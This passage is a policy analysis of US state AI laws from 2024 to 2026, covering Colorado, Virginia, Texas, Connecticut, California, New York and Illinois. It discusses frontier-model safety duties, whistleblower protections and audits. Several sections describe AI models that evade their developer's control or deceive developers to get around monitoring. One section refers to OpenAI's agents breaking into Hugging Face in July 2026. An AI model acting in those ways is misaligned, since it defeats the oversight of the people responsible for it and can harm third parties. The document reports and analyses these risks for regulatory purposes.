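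The US Department of Justice asked to join the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports the department's argument that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion. The department relied partly on the act's definition of discrimination, which covered unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order against such laws.

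Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that Weiser and xAI filed the agreement jointly on the day the Justice Department moved to intervene, and that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both requests within hours and suspended the deadlines in the case. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) describes a 27 April order as a temporary restraining order, which sounds more like a defeat for the state. On either account, the judge had not ruled on whether the act was constitutional.

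The suit was still pending when Polis signed the replacement law in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay that law too. The new law removes the duty that both xAI and the Justice Department attacked most directly, so they would have to rework much of their case. A claim that the remaining disclosure duties compel speech would be easier to carry over.

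### The replacement: SB 26-189

The legislature began considering SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Polis signed it two days later. The bill had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, though he was not enthusiastic about the circumstances. According to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, he told colleagues that the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing of the Capitol.

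The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the 2024 act's term "high-risk" and regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT covers software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about individuals.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
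| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Documentation for deployers | Uses, data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, data categories, limits and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the consumer where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
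| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and cure it | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

The law relies on existing anti-discrimination statutes instead of the duty of care, and divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract that makes one company pay for the other's discrimination is void. The law also gives special treatment to insurers, lenders, schools, health-care organisations and makers of medical devices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Each already had its own regulators and had reason to ask for an exemption from a second set of rules.

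**General-purpose language models.** The 2024 act exempted chat technology whose usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, but only until someone made the chatbot a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A customer could therefore turn a developer's model into a high-risk system. The 2026 act exempts a chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output for them. If the retailer from the earlier example breaches such a policy by using a general chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer loses the exemption and owes applicants a notice. The chatbot's developer apparently doesn't owe documentation or anything else, because it did not sell the model for that purpose.

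This protects companies such as OpenAI and xAI from most of the law. The act mentions "large language models" only when it exempts spreadsheets that do not use them. Like its predecessor, the new law has no provision specific to frontier models.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a separate law, HB 26-1263, which the legislature also passed in May 2026. The law requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and prepare for users who talk about suicide. Colorado thus moved from one broad statute to separate laws for two uses of AI, which is closer to the vertical approach.

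Both laws start on 1 January 2027. The repeal of the 2024 act takes effect on the same date, but the old act's duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, so on paper they seem to have applied for the last six months of that year. This mattered little in practice, because only the attorney general could enforce them, and Weiser had confirmed that he would not do so over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

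Weiser must adopt rules on consumer rights and on disclosures after adverse decisions by the time the law takes effect. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft extends duties to "midstream" developers, those between the original developer and the deployer, and specifies what counts as meaningful human review. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for 26 October, which left about two months to finish the rules. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

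### Virginia: one veto ends the bill

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in February 2025. Like Colorado's act, Delegate Michelle Maldonado's bill required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, documentation from developers, and risk management and impact assessments from deployers. It would have taken effect in July 2026. Both measures dealt with decisions on jobs, loans and housing, not catastrophic risk.

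Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's bill on 24 March 2025. He argued that it would discourage investment and job creation, that a rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-changing industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms and start-ups. He also said that existing state law already covered discrimination, privacy and the use of data, and that his own executive order on AI had set safeguards for the state government.

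Polis had similar worries about Colorado's act but signed it, trusting legislators to improve it within two years. By March 2025, when Youngkin was considering Virginia's similar bill, they had not yet done so. That can only have weakened the case for signing the bill and fixing it afterwards.

Virginia took a smaller step in 2026 with SB 384, which orders a study of independent verification of AI, meaning checks by outside bodies rather than by the company that built or uses a system. This is more relevant to frontier safety than anything in HB 2094, because the most important claims about a frontier model come from its own developer. The study imposes no duties on companies, which probably explains much of its appeal.

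### Texas: a broad bill becomes a list of banned purposes

In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. It combined Colorado-style duties on developers and deployers with bans on certain uses of AI, somewhat like the EU's list of prohibited practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan used the bill to show how an employer might end up writing an impact assessment for a job advertisement.

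Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which kept the name but dropped the general duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, infringe constitutional rights, produce child sexual abuse material, or encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A discriminatory effect does not by itself prove intent. State agencies face further limits, including a ban on social scoring, and must tell people when they are interacting with AI.

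The Texas attorney general alone enforces the law and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The state also created an advisory council and a sandbox that gives companies relief from some state rules for up to three years.

In Texas's HB 149, the ban on encouraging violence or crime comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but it covers only intentional conduct, which makes it nearly useless for that purpose. No frontier developer builds a model to help terrorists. The danger is that someone else will use the model that way or that the model will act against its developer's wishes, and neither would violate the law.

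### How a frontier chapter would probably have fared

None of these states enacted a frontier chapter, so any account of how one would have fared is inference. The best evidence is the model section in Colorado's 2024 bill, which legislators removed. Safety duties for a handful of frontier developers might have met less resistance than copyright and documentation duties for every maker of a general-purpose model. But they would also have been stricter, and Rodriguez would have had a month to defend them, compared with the EU's three years.

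If the signed act had included a frontier chapter, the chapter would probably have been delayed along with the rest. Legislators could have given it a separate start date, as the EU did for its model rules, but someone with enough leverage would have had to insist on it. Rodriguez could not secure even his own changes to the hiring rules in those negotiations. The enforcement halt of April 2026 would also have threatened the chapter, because it covered the whole 2024 act. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument has no obvious bearing on bioweapons, but xAI would have had good reason to seek protection from the frontier duties in the same agreement.

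A frontier chapter in Colorado's AI Act would have been in the greatest danger in May, when SB 26-189 repealed and re-enacted the whole of the relevant part of the state's code. The chapter would have been lost unless someone wrote it into the new text. The EU's Omnibus, by contrast, amended particular articles, so the model rules stayed in force unless negotiators changed them. Colorado's constitution also confines each bill to a single subject named in its title, and SB 26-189's title covered only automated decisions about consumers, so sponsors would have needed a wider title or a second bill.

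At best, legislators could have rescued frontier rules by passing them in a second bill, as they did for chatbots in the same month. EU companies had been following the model rules for months before the Omnibus, with a code and a regulator in place, whereas Colorado's act had never taken effect. A Colorado frontier chapter that had started on time would have had some of the same protection. Enforcement would still have depended on an attorney general's office that expected to spend less than half of one person's time on the new act, and that would have needed staff able to judge the safety tests of companies such as OpenAI.

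If Virginia's bill had included a chapter on frontier models, Youngkin's veto would have ended it along with the rest. His complaint about small firms does not apply to frontier developers, so he would have needed another reason to veto a separate frontier bill. In Texas, Capriglione kept bans that cost ordinary businesses little and dropped duties to assess and document risk. Frontier rules mostly impose duties like the ones he dropped, but they would have applied to very few Texas businesses, so he might have kept a short version if its supporters had asked for little more than disclosure.

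## Connecticut: from the failed SB 2 to the enacted SB 5

In the spring of 2024, while Colorado was passing its AI act, the Connecticut Senate passed a very similar bill, SB 2. State senator James Maroney, the Democrat behind it, could not get it through the House that year or the next. In 2026 he succeeded with SB 5, which has much weaker rules on automated decisions than SB 2, covers many new subjects and includes a short frontier provision.

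### How SB 2 failed twice

The 2024 bill shared the core of Colorado's act, with the same duty of reasonable care (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024) and the same test for high-risk systems (Future of Privacy Forum, *Setting the Stage*). A substitute text (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024) would have required developers to start documenting these systems for their customers in July 2025.

The Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April 2024. LegiScan's *CT SB00002* (2024) shows that the House put it on its calendar the next day but took no further action. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had threatened to veto the bill.

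Maroney's 2025 version kept the core rules on high-risk AI, but this time the Senate removed them before voting. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025), Senate Amendment A deleted the sections on reasonable care, developers, deployers, general-purpose AI, synthetic content and enforcement by the attorney general. The amended bill contained mostly disclosures, programmes and studies, along with provisions on intimate images and data privacy. The House did not vote on that version either. Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) attributes the 2025 failure to business concerns.

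The 2024 and 2025 drafts both put duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these had little to do with catastrophic risk. As introduced in 2024, SB 2 would have made developers build in safeguards against generating unlawful content, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 2025 draft would have required them to document any model that a high-risk system could use. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research explains that deployers would have needed these documents to complete impact assessments, understand the model's outputs and monitor its performance. Once the Senate dropped the deployers' duties, the documents lost most of their purpose. A frontier rule that did not depend on the high-risk rules could have survived this amendment.

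### What SB 5 contains

The Senate passed SB 5 by 32 votes to 4 on 21 April 2026, and the House followed by 131 to 17 on 1 May. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history shows that Lamont signed it on 27 May. The law, Public Act 26-15, is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). It has 39 sections, and its main rules for companies cover these subjects:

- **Hiring.** From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and staff when they are interacting with an automated decision tool, unless it is obvious. Employers must also give written notice before using its output in a decision.
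- **AI companions.** From January 2027, companion chatbots must detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. Operators must take measures to keep them from romantic or sexual conversations with minors.
- **Provenance.** Generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users must, where reasonable, embed data in images, audio and video showing that AI made or altered them.
- **Social media.** From January 2028, platforms need parental consent to show minors a personalised feed, and the default limit is one hour a day.
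- **Layoffs.** From October 2026, employers that file federal notices of mass layoffs must tell the state whether AI or another technological change was a reason.
- **Frontier models.** Developers of the largest models must protect employees who report catastrophic risks.

Much of the rest of the Act promotes AI training. It sets up a Connecticut AI Academy offering online courses and requires home-visiting programmes for families with infants to tell parents about the Academy.

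### Why the third attempt passed

SB 5's supporters presented it as a measure for children and workers that would not hold back business. When the House took up the bill, Representative Roland Lemar said it was about "protecting people without stopping that innovation". At the signing, Maroney spoke of chatbots, bias in hiring and AI literacy, according to the National Law Review (2026). Lamont said the state could no longer wait for Washington to act, which suggests he would have preferred a federal law.

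Maroney gave up a lot between SB 2 and SB 5. SB 2 had covered decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and more. SB 5 covers only employment decisions, and it has neither a duty of care nor impact assessments for private companies. Employers cannot use an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination complaint, but a court may consider evidence that they tested it for bias. The hiring rules became weaker still during the 2026 session. The General Law Committee's version, described in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), gave people the right to correct wrong third-party data used in a decision about them and the right to human review where technically feasible, but the Act includes neither.

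These concessions cannot fully explain the result, because the Senate had already removed the duty of care from SB 2 in 2025 and the House still did not vote on it. Lamont's involvement is a better explanation. According to the National Law Review, the governor, the attorney general and Maroney developed SB 5 together, and the governor was unlikely to veto a bill that included his own proposals. Concern about chatbots probably helped too. The Senate Democrats' testimony cited minors whom AI companions had encouraged to attempt suicide, and a murder-suicide in Greenwich linked to a chatbot.

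The legislature also made SB 5 cheaper. At the committee stage, several state agencies warned that the governor's budget had no money for their new tasks. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that the Senate's floor amendment removed a technology advisory board and a research hub on AI and work. An early draft would also have created an AI Policy Office to run a regulatory sandbox. The final Act only orders the state to plan a sandbox and recommend legislation by January 2028.

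### The frontier part

Section 2 of the Act uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53. The section applies to anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains, or intends to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year.

The definition of catastrophic risk also follows SB 53 closely, but it leaves out one cause on California's list, a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The omission is less serious than it looks because an escaped model that then launched a cyberattack would still qualify.

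Connecticut's drafters also wrote that catastrophic risk comes from a "frontier model" but never defined the term. The law firm Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* points out that the compute threshold is in the definition of the developer instead. A court would probably read "frontier model" as a model above that threshold, but an employee worried about a smaller model from the same company could not be sure of protection.

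**Retaliation.** Since 1 October 2026, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or agree to any rule, policy or contract that lets managers punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing serious risks, such as stolen model weights, loss of control over a model or a model that deceives its developer. They need reasonable cause to believe the company's activity poses "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

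The Act forbids rules and contracts that permit retaliation, but does not directly forbid a manager to dismiss someone without citing a rule. A court might treat such a dismissal as enforcement of an unwritten policy. Hunton and the National Law Review both summarise the provision more broadly, as a ban on retaliation. The Act also doesn't specify who must receive the report, so it is unclear whether an employee who went to a journalist would be protected.

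Other employees have less protection. The Act also bars policies that punish any employee for conduct covered by Connecticut's existing whistleblower law, such as reporting suspected illegal conduct to the authorities. But a developer can create a catastrophic risk without breaking any law, so a product engineer who noticed one by chance could have no protection for reporting it.

**Internal reports.** By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a process through which the same risk staff can report dangers anonymously. If a biosecurity tester reports that a new model gives expert help with a pathogen and that managers plan to release it anyway, the company must give her reasonable updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share her report and the updates with its officers and directors, except any she accuses of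 wrongdoing.

The directors could then read the report and approve the release without breaking this law. A February 2026 committee draft would have prevented that by requiring the company to investigate and, if the report proved correct, to "immediately take action to eliminate such danger". Legislators deleted this duty before the final vote.

| | Committee draft, February 2026 | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|
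| Evading control as a cause of catastrophic risk | Included | Omitted |
| After an employee's report | Company must investigate | Company must report on any investigation |
| If the danger is real | Company must eliminate it immediately | No duty |
| Updates to the employee | Monthly, until a final one | "Reasonable" |
| Power to write detailed rules | Commissioner of Consumer Protection | Nobody |
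| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The February version of Section 2 was short, but it would have been among the most demanding frontier provisions in the country because it required a company to act on a danger its own staff had found. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires disclosure. Section 2's weak point was its penalty, which was too small to worry a company with $500 million in revenue.

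The Act kept the maximum fine of $1,000, which is far below the top fines in SB 53. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and the order stays in force during an appeal. That is a more serious threat than the fine, especially to a company with a policy of punishing whistleblowers. The Act gives employees no new right to sue.

### What the Act leaves out

Public Act 26-15 does not require frontier developers to write or publish a safety framework, test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to the state or undergo outside audits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, SB 5 would not have required the company to tell Connecticut, even if the frontier part had been in force. The state depends on employees to raise concerns, and developers must send employees' internal reports to their directors but not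 to the attorney general.

The closest equivalent to an audit in the Act is a voluntary pilot programme. From July 2027, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent organisations to check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage and other harms. The floor amendment added independent verification after Andrew Freedman, head of an organisation called Fathom, asked the committee for it. A company that passes can use the result as evidence when someone sues it for injury or property damage, but not when the state sues. The pilot could cover frontier models if their developers volunteered, but the Act doesn't require any organisation to check for catastrophic risks. Each organisation applying for approval chooses which risks to verify and proposes an acceptable level of risk.

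### Why the frontier part survived

Legislators must have noticed the frontier part. It was Section 2 of a long bill, and the committee put it first in its statement of reasons, where it warned that frontier models could help bad actors cause catastrophic damage.

The frontier part probably won few votes, however. Some witnesses at the hearing on 4 March 2026 welcomed its whistleblower protection, but they all had other reasons to support the bill. Representative Nick Menapace called the protection essential to public safety, and the teachers' union AFT Connecticut supported it along with the rules on transparency and collective bargaining. Rock Vitale, who runs a company that helps businesses adopt AI, argued that recent news about Anthropic and the Pentagon showed the need for it. Maroney, Lamont and Attorney General William Tong did not mention frontier models in the remarks quoted from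 the signing. Two weeks before the protection took effect, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) listed the Act's chatbot and hiring rules but not its frontier rules. Tong addressed that notice mainly to consumers, which may explain the omission.

There was also little opposition. Restaurants, hospitals, banks, colleges and staffing firms concentrated on the hiring rules, and the committee's summary of the testimony lists no frontier developer as a witness. The technology lobby CCIA objected to several definitions, including those of "foundation model" and "frontier developer". The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of universities and their partners, worried that the law might cover academic researchers, though the threshold of 10^26 operations makes that unlikely. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, considered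 the bar for catastrophic risk far too high and asked for more risk tiers, like those in the EU AI Act.

The part's small size is the most convincing explanation for its survival. It cost the state almost nothing, applied to a handful of companies and required little of them. Legislators could also rewrite the hiring rules several times without touching it. But they weakened it even though few witnesses had criticised it, so being in a popular bill gave its content little protection. The published record does not show who wanted the changes.

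Maroney might have been able to pass more requirements. California's law already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the same duty in Connecticut would have added little to their burden. But it would have drawn the attention of companies that had so far stayed away from the hearing, and Lamont had already threatened to veto two of Maroney's bills.

Instead, the Act leaves further rules to a working group, which must propose legislation by 1 February 2027 on the use of general-purpose models. Business representatives hold eight of its 16 votes, enough to block any proposal if they vote together.

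## Frontier-only statutes in California, New York and Illinois

Connecticut took most of its definitions for frontier developers from California's SB 53. California enacted that law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter frontier bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Under its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to take three steps before training a model. It had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, build the ability to promptly shut down training and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical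 infrastructure. It also had to state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual compliance statement. Companies that rented out computing power would have had to identify customers buying enough of it to train such a model.

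The bill would have left the courts to decide which risks from an AI model were unreasonable, with almost no precedent to guide them. If a developer's breach killed someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sued for damages and a share of the model's training cost. A company could have broken the law by releasing a model even if it had published everything it knew about the model's dangers.

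Legislators softened the bill before the final votes. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that late amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

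The second objection is the reasoning behind a horizontal law, and resembles the argument that France, Germany and Italy made against model rules in 2023. It fits catastrophic risk poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is using one of its most basic functions, and no hospital or bank is involved. The point about small models is better, but it supports covering more models, not requiring less of the large ones.

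Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, has the same compute threshold and also ignores the setting in which people use a model, so his complaints about those features cannot have been decisive. Wiener had changed what the bill required of developers, and Newsom now had a report from his own experts to support it.

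### The expert report and the second bill

Newsom announced the expert group along with the veto. Fortune (2024) reported that he had chosen Fei-Fei Li to lead it. Li, a prominent AI researcher, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had raised $230 million. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

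The group published its final report in June 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it extensively in its analysis of SB 53. The experts advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They wanted developers to disclose the risks they found and the safeguards they used, and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies hiding what they knew, in that case that smoking causes cancer. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers, independent evaluation, and protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. None of the recommendations that the committee describes would make developers liable for harm or require a shutdown switch.

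Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill then included annual outside audits, to start in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. In early September 2025 legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents of the bill. They made several other cuts at the same time:

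- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors, such as outside testers, lost whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used inside the company, and would send confidential summaries to the state.
- Some kinds of safety incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.
- The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covered.

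The Assembly passed this version by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate by 29 to 8 (PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*). Fewer than half as many Assembly members voted against it as had voted against SB 1047, while the Senate vote was almost the same. The concessions probably mattered most to Newsom, since Wiener had won comfortable majorities for the stricter bill too.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors. The Assembly committee understood this as a duty to explain whether and how the developer manages catastrophic risk, with no set standard to meet. A company could apparently comply by writing that it uses no outside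 assessors. It must review the framework once a year and may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card or system card with this information is enough. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

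Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law exempts them from public-records requests.

**Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four events qualify:

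- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

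If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be on this list, but the EU code of practice would give the developer five days to report it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would also be hard to classify. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so California would have been entitled to a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. The definition in SB 1047 would have fitted the attack much better. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the bill gave the developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

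**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They can sue if the company punishes them for reporting. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Unlike Connecticut's version, California's also clearly covers dangers from the developer's smaller models. Older California law protects other staff who report breaches of SB 53, but they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no rule.

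### New York: a frontier law reopened before it took effect

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It defined covered developers by what they had spent on computing power, required a safety protocol and gave them 72 hours to report an incident. It also barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A repeat offence could cost up to $30 million, thirty times SB 53's maximum.

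Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it in the new year. New York governors often do this, and lawyers call the agreed changes chapter amendments. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

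Most of the amendments brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the highest penalties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they also replaced the test of $100 million in computing costs with California's two tiers, in which the heavier duties depend on revenue above $500 million. The original act would have fully covered a start-up that spent a billion dollars of investors' money on training but had little revenue, while the final act gives it only the lighter duties.

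New York's law differs from California's in several ways. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which CIO Dive reports as running from when the developer learns of the incident. Cooley also lists additions on ownership disclosure and oversight. The most important is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write rules for frontier developers, so it could specify how detailed a safety framework has to be. California's SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power, and its Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

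When New York reopened its act, every concession had to be made in the frontier rules, because the act covered nothing else. The EU could bargain over high-risk products and leave its model rules almost untouched. Hochul and the legislature had settled the terms before they began, and they finished in just over three months. Colorado's governor had signed with similar doubts but without an agreed text, and the state took two years.

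The amendments can also be seen as the last stage of passing the act. Hochul could have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and legislators may have preferred a weaker law to none. On that view, New York mostly confirms the pattern from California, that a governor would accept a frontier statute based on disclosure but not one that specified when developers must hold a model back.

### Illinois: an annual audit

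Illinois passed the audit requirement that California had dropped. The state Senate approved SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*). The House passed it unanimously five days later (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

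DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois requires every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when its disclosure and whistleblower rules begin. Large developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet the framework and audit rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

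| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
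| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's votes are strong evidence that a frontier AI law can pass even if it requires more than disclosure. The audit requirement may have been easier to accept there because developers already had to publish frameworks in California and would soon have to in New York, so the only new cost was the auditor. Legislators had also delayed the requirement until 2028. Developers' objections may also have carried less weight in Illinois because frontier developers are concentrated in California, where they are major employers.

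The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three statutes a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) instead describes an emerging patchwork. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid them.

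A developer will probably follow the strictest version of each duty. After a serious incident, it would report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and could send California the same report, twelve days before California's deadline. It would commission one audit for Illinois, and the findings would be relevant to nearly all its duties in the other two states. For now, the three laws are therefore better described as a national standard. That description could become less accurate once New York's office starts writing its own rules, and Congress may displace all three laws.

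### California returns to auditors

California returned to the subject of audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two tiers the laws create.

Under AB 1405, anyone who offers audits in California of compliance with state AI law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or other interest is likely to impair their objectivity. An auditor who was materially responsible at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Audit firms must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years.

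SB 813 creates the voluntary tier, in which the state approves "independent verification organizations". An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. Fathom, which also persuaded Connecticut to try independent verification, sponsored the bill. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presents it as carrying out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. The panel had supported outside evaluation, but the audits were still dropped from SB 53.

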